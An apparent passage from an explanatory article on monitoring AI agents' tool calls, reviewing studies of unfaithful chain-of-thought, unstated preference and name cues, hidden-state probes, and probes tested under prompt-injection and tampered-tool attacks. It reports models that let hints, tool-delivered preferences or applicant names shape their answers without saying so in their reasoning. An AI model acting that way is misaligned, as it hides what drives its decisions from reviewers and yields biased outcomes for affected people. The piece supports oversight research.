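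Some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence to mention. When Young only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, 186 answers switched to it. Chance could explain a sizeable part of the 650 changes that followed the claim about an earlier answer.

The rates also depend on the judging method. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3%. Sonnet was stricter because it judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Earlier research found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8%, but Young used more explicit hints.

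A reviewer who sees only the final answer will miss much more than one who also reads the reasoning. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Cues from tools and names

Agents also encounter cues in the emails and documents their tools return. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied such cues in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models questions about 100 scenarios, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They put the same evidence of the user's preferences either in the user's message or in a tool's result. Among the answers that matched the preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

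All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as browsing history, than when a summary gave the preference directly. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two sources by at most 7 points.

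Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no firm side without the cue, but an answer could still match the preference by coincidence. If models paid less attention to tool results, more of those matches would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap. The study also didn't test cues in a model's initial instructions, where tool names usually appear.

The closest evidence on names comes from hiring decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software that proposes details that might affect a decision and creates pairs of applications that differ in only one of those details. The software reports a detail if changing it shifts decisions significantly and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. Five of the seven models tested chose to interview applicants more often when their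 names suggested that they were Black, by 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points, and their reasoning mostly didn't cite the name.

Some individual decisions probably flipped by chance, so the reasoning may have omitted the name because the name didn't affect them. Models may also avoid citing race for reasons that don't apply to a tool's name. Still, the study shows that a name can shift a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning, and the same software could test tool names.

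In other cases, the cue is easy to find in the reasoning. *VisualTrust* (2026) placed misleading claims on the screen in videos and examined 300 cases in which a claim had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Depending on the model, 75 to 100% of the reasoning texts cited the claim as evidence, compared with only 4 to 5% when the answer stayed right. Some of the misled models noted conflicting evidence but explained it away 86% of the time, much as Claude Opus 4.7 did after finding a real company with its target's name.

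A reviewer therefore has a good chance of noticing when the model's stated reasoning uses a name as evidence. A name that makes one option slightly more likely without being cited as a reason may be harder to spot, though none of these studies directly compares the two cases.

A reviewer can check whether the agent's reasoning compares the tool's documentation with the request, for example by noting that `cancel_meeting` doesn't notify other attendees. If the reasoning makes no such comparison, the reviewer has a reason to check the call, but still doesn't know that the tool's name caused it. Searching the reasoning for the name won't help, because the agent has to write the name to make the call and could naturally write "I'll use `cancel_meeting` to cancel the meeting" whether or not the name decided the choice.

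### How a probe scores a call

A probe, like the one Qi and colleagues used, reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. A language model processes each token, or piece of text, in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called a hidden state. A developer can use hidden states to check tool calls as follows:

1. Collect many past calls and record the hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the last token of each call.
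2. Label each call 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong.
3. Fit a classifier that gives each number in the hidden state a weight, so that wrong calls tend to get higher scores.
4. Hold each new call, calculate its score, and block or review the call if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

A linear probe calculates

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

where z is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To calculate w·z, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and b was −0.1. Then w·z + b would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, and the probe would put the chance of an error at about 73%.

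Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen wrong call higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it doesn't show what share of a probe's alarms would be false.

### Predicting whether the agent needs a tool

A probe can also read the hidden state before the model starts to write. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the hidden state at the last input token to predict whether a task required a tool. They had each model attempt every task without tools, then labelled the tool unnecessary if the model succeeded and necessary if it failed. After training on 900 tasks, the probes achieved AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 new ones, across six models.

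Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool worked less well. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it often described a call without making a valid one. When the researchers instead used the probe to choose the response's opening sentence, such as one saying the model could solve the task directly, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

The title somewhat overstates the evidence. A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use, and some of that information may be superficial, such as the larger numbers in hard arithmetic tasks. AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 within each difficulty level, so the probe wasn't relying on difficulty alone. But it could have learned which kinds of task each model usually failed.

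### Probes, perplexity and single neurons

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect wrong tool calls by 18 open-weight models on 750 requests from BFCL, a public test of tool calling. They applied the probes to the model's internal activity at the last token of each finished call and compared them with perplexity, which measures how unlikely the call was under the model's own probabilities.

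Probes achieved AUROCs above 0.80 at most layers in most of the models analysed. Their average AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion, and they worked best on the middle to late layers. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones. Many probes still scored above 0.75 on kinds of error absent from their training data, which suggests that they had learned something fairly general about wrong calls.

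There is little evidence for each model. Yeats and colleagues analysed only models that were right more than 80% of the time and used 30% of the requests for testing, so each test set contained fewer than 45 errors. Their list of errors includes invented tools, unnecessary calls and wrong values, but has no separate category for choosing an existing tool that doesn't suit the request.

In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for detectors that need far fewer numbers. For each kind of failure, their method selects a small set of neurons, which are single units inside a layer. On four Qwen3 models, AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00 for needless calls and for missing ones, where the model failed to make a call it needed, and 0.86 to 0.90 for calls with wrong arguments. Detecting missing calls took only 1 or 2 neurons, while needless calls took 2 to 16 and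 wrong arguments about 128.

The near-perfect scores come from an easier task than a working agent would face. Ke and colleagues ran each prompt eight times and kept only those where the model's decision was always right or always wrong. This excluded the borderline prompts, where a warning might be most useful. Random sets of neurons also detected failures almost as well as the selected set of the same size.

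Ke and colleagues also used their detectors to decide when to adjust the model's internal activity. Across six models, this reduced needless tool calls from 13.1% to 2.6%, and on tasks that required a tool, it raised correct calls from 68.9% to 83.1%. In some of the tests for needless calls, the only available tool was plausible but unsuitable. This is close to the error in the calendar example, but the researchers didn't vary the tool's name, so the tests can't show whether the name led the model to call it.

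For a model that reasons before acting, the probe may work better at the end of the reasoning than before it. On Qwen3-4B, the probe's average precision for needless calls rose from 0.08 before the reasoning to 0.68 at its end. Average precision summarizes how often the calls it flags are in fact needless. The decision to make a needless call seems to form largely while the model reasons.

### When the conditions change

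Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) reported much weaker results in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* They trained probes on ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, then tested the probes on new tasks under ordinary conditions and three kinds of attack, including tampered tools and malicious text in tool results.

The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.73 across three models and four conditions. The lowest score came from Qwen2.5-14B when an attack tried to override the system's instructions. A simpler measure, the model's average uncertainty about each token of the call, had a higher AUROC in all 12 comparisons, with values from 0.71 to 0.82. Only the difference for Qwen2.5-14B under the override attack was statistically reliable after correcting for the number of tests.

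Attacks can't be the whole explanation, because the probes scored only 0.62 to 0.70 on ordinary tasks. The study also reverses the ranking that Yeats and colleagues found. For Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary tasks, the probe scored 0.62, while the negative average log-probability of the call's tokens scored about 0.80. The latter measure is the logarithm of perplexity, so it puts calls in the same order as perplexity and has the same AUROC.

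Bhandari and Lingthep's design put the probes at a disadvantage. The probes used only the final layer's activity at the last token before the call, while the uncertainty measures used the call itself. Yeats and colleagues probed the finished call and found that earlier layers often worked better. Bhandari and Lingthep also had only 1,027 training records for all three models. Their results don't show that every probe would fail under attack, but a developer should compare a probe with simple uncertainty measures on the agent's own tasks before committing to the extra work a probe requires.

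### How the decision to call a tool forms

Probes show what information someone can read from a model's internal activity, but not whether the model uses that information to make a decision. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the decision changes.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept pairs where the model called a tool for one version but not the other. In Qwen3-8B, they copied the layer 24 hidden state at the last token before the response from the "write" version into the "discuss" version. This restored the tool call every time.

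They then averaged the difference between the two hidden states over 300 pairs:

tool-call vector = average of (state with "write" − state with "discuss").

Adding this vector made the model start a tool call, and subtracting it stopped the call. The vector worked less reliably in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where adding it turned 70% of text replies into tool calls and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. The researchers found similar vectors in seven models from three families.

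The model seems to call a tool unless something in the request suppresses it. With the full instructions, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutral request and 0.004 for one with a verb such as "discuss". The probability was almost 0 for both requests without the template that shows how to format a call, and almost 1 for both with only the template. Much of the tendency to call a tool therefore came from the template rather than the user's task.

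This is good causal evidence that one word can determine whether a model calls a tool. But a request to "discuss" something is different from a request to "write" it, so the model was right to treat them differently. Gong and colleagues also didn't examine which tool the model chose. Their vector could help test whether an irrelevant tag affects the same internal state, but it can't identify a call to the wrong tool.

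### What a detector of name-driven errors would need

The probes in these studies predict whether a tool call is unnecessary, missing or wrong, but they don't separate errors caused by a tool's name from other errors. Qi and colleagues' probe comes closest, because it detects a mismatch between the tool a model expects and the tools on its list. No study here has trained or tested a detector on errors where swapping the names of two existing tools changed the model's choice.

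Training such a detector would require running the same requests many times with each set of tool names. Suppose an agent picks the wrong tool in 10% of runs with neutral names and in 40% when the wrong tool has a tempting name. If the name only adds errors, it causes about three-quarters of the wrong choices made with the tempting name, but nobody can tell which ones. The clearest training examples would be requests where the agent is nearly always right with neutral names and nearly always wrong with the tempting one.

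The training data would also have to include other outcomes, so that the probe couldn't succeed by spotting a suspicious name:

| Names | Agent's choice | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting name on the wrong tool | Wrong tool | Probably name-driven |
| Tempting name on the wrong tool | Right tool | Not an error |
| Tempting name on the right tool | Right tool | Not an error |
| Neutral names | Wrong tool | Error with another cause |

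The test should use tools and names that weren't in the training data. Otherwise the probe might use a shortcut of its own by learning that `cancel_meeting` was often wrong. Ke and colleagues dealt with a similar risk by leaving BFCL out of their data on wrong arguments. BFCL's calls were so rarely wrong that a probe could have scored well by recognising which collection a request came from.

Yang and colleagues trained agents to search when they saw a tag, and they already have pairs of prompts that differ only in that tag. Their `[WEB_INDEX_742]` agent rarely searched on grade-school maths problems without the tag, so the tag accounts for about 98% of its searches on tagged ones. They didn't train a probe. To do so, they would also need examples of useful searches, which come mainly from factual questions, so the probe could separate the two groups just by telling maths from general knowledge.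 Pairs of tools with swapped names would avoid this problem because the request stays the same.

As with Qi and colleagues' method, developers who rent a model usually can't use these probes. The company that provides the model may also show them only a summary of the model's reasoning. The company could run a probe itself and report the score with each call. Developers who run an open-weight model can train their own probe, but they would have to retest it, and probably retrain it, whenever they changed the model.
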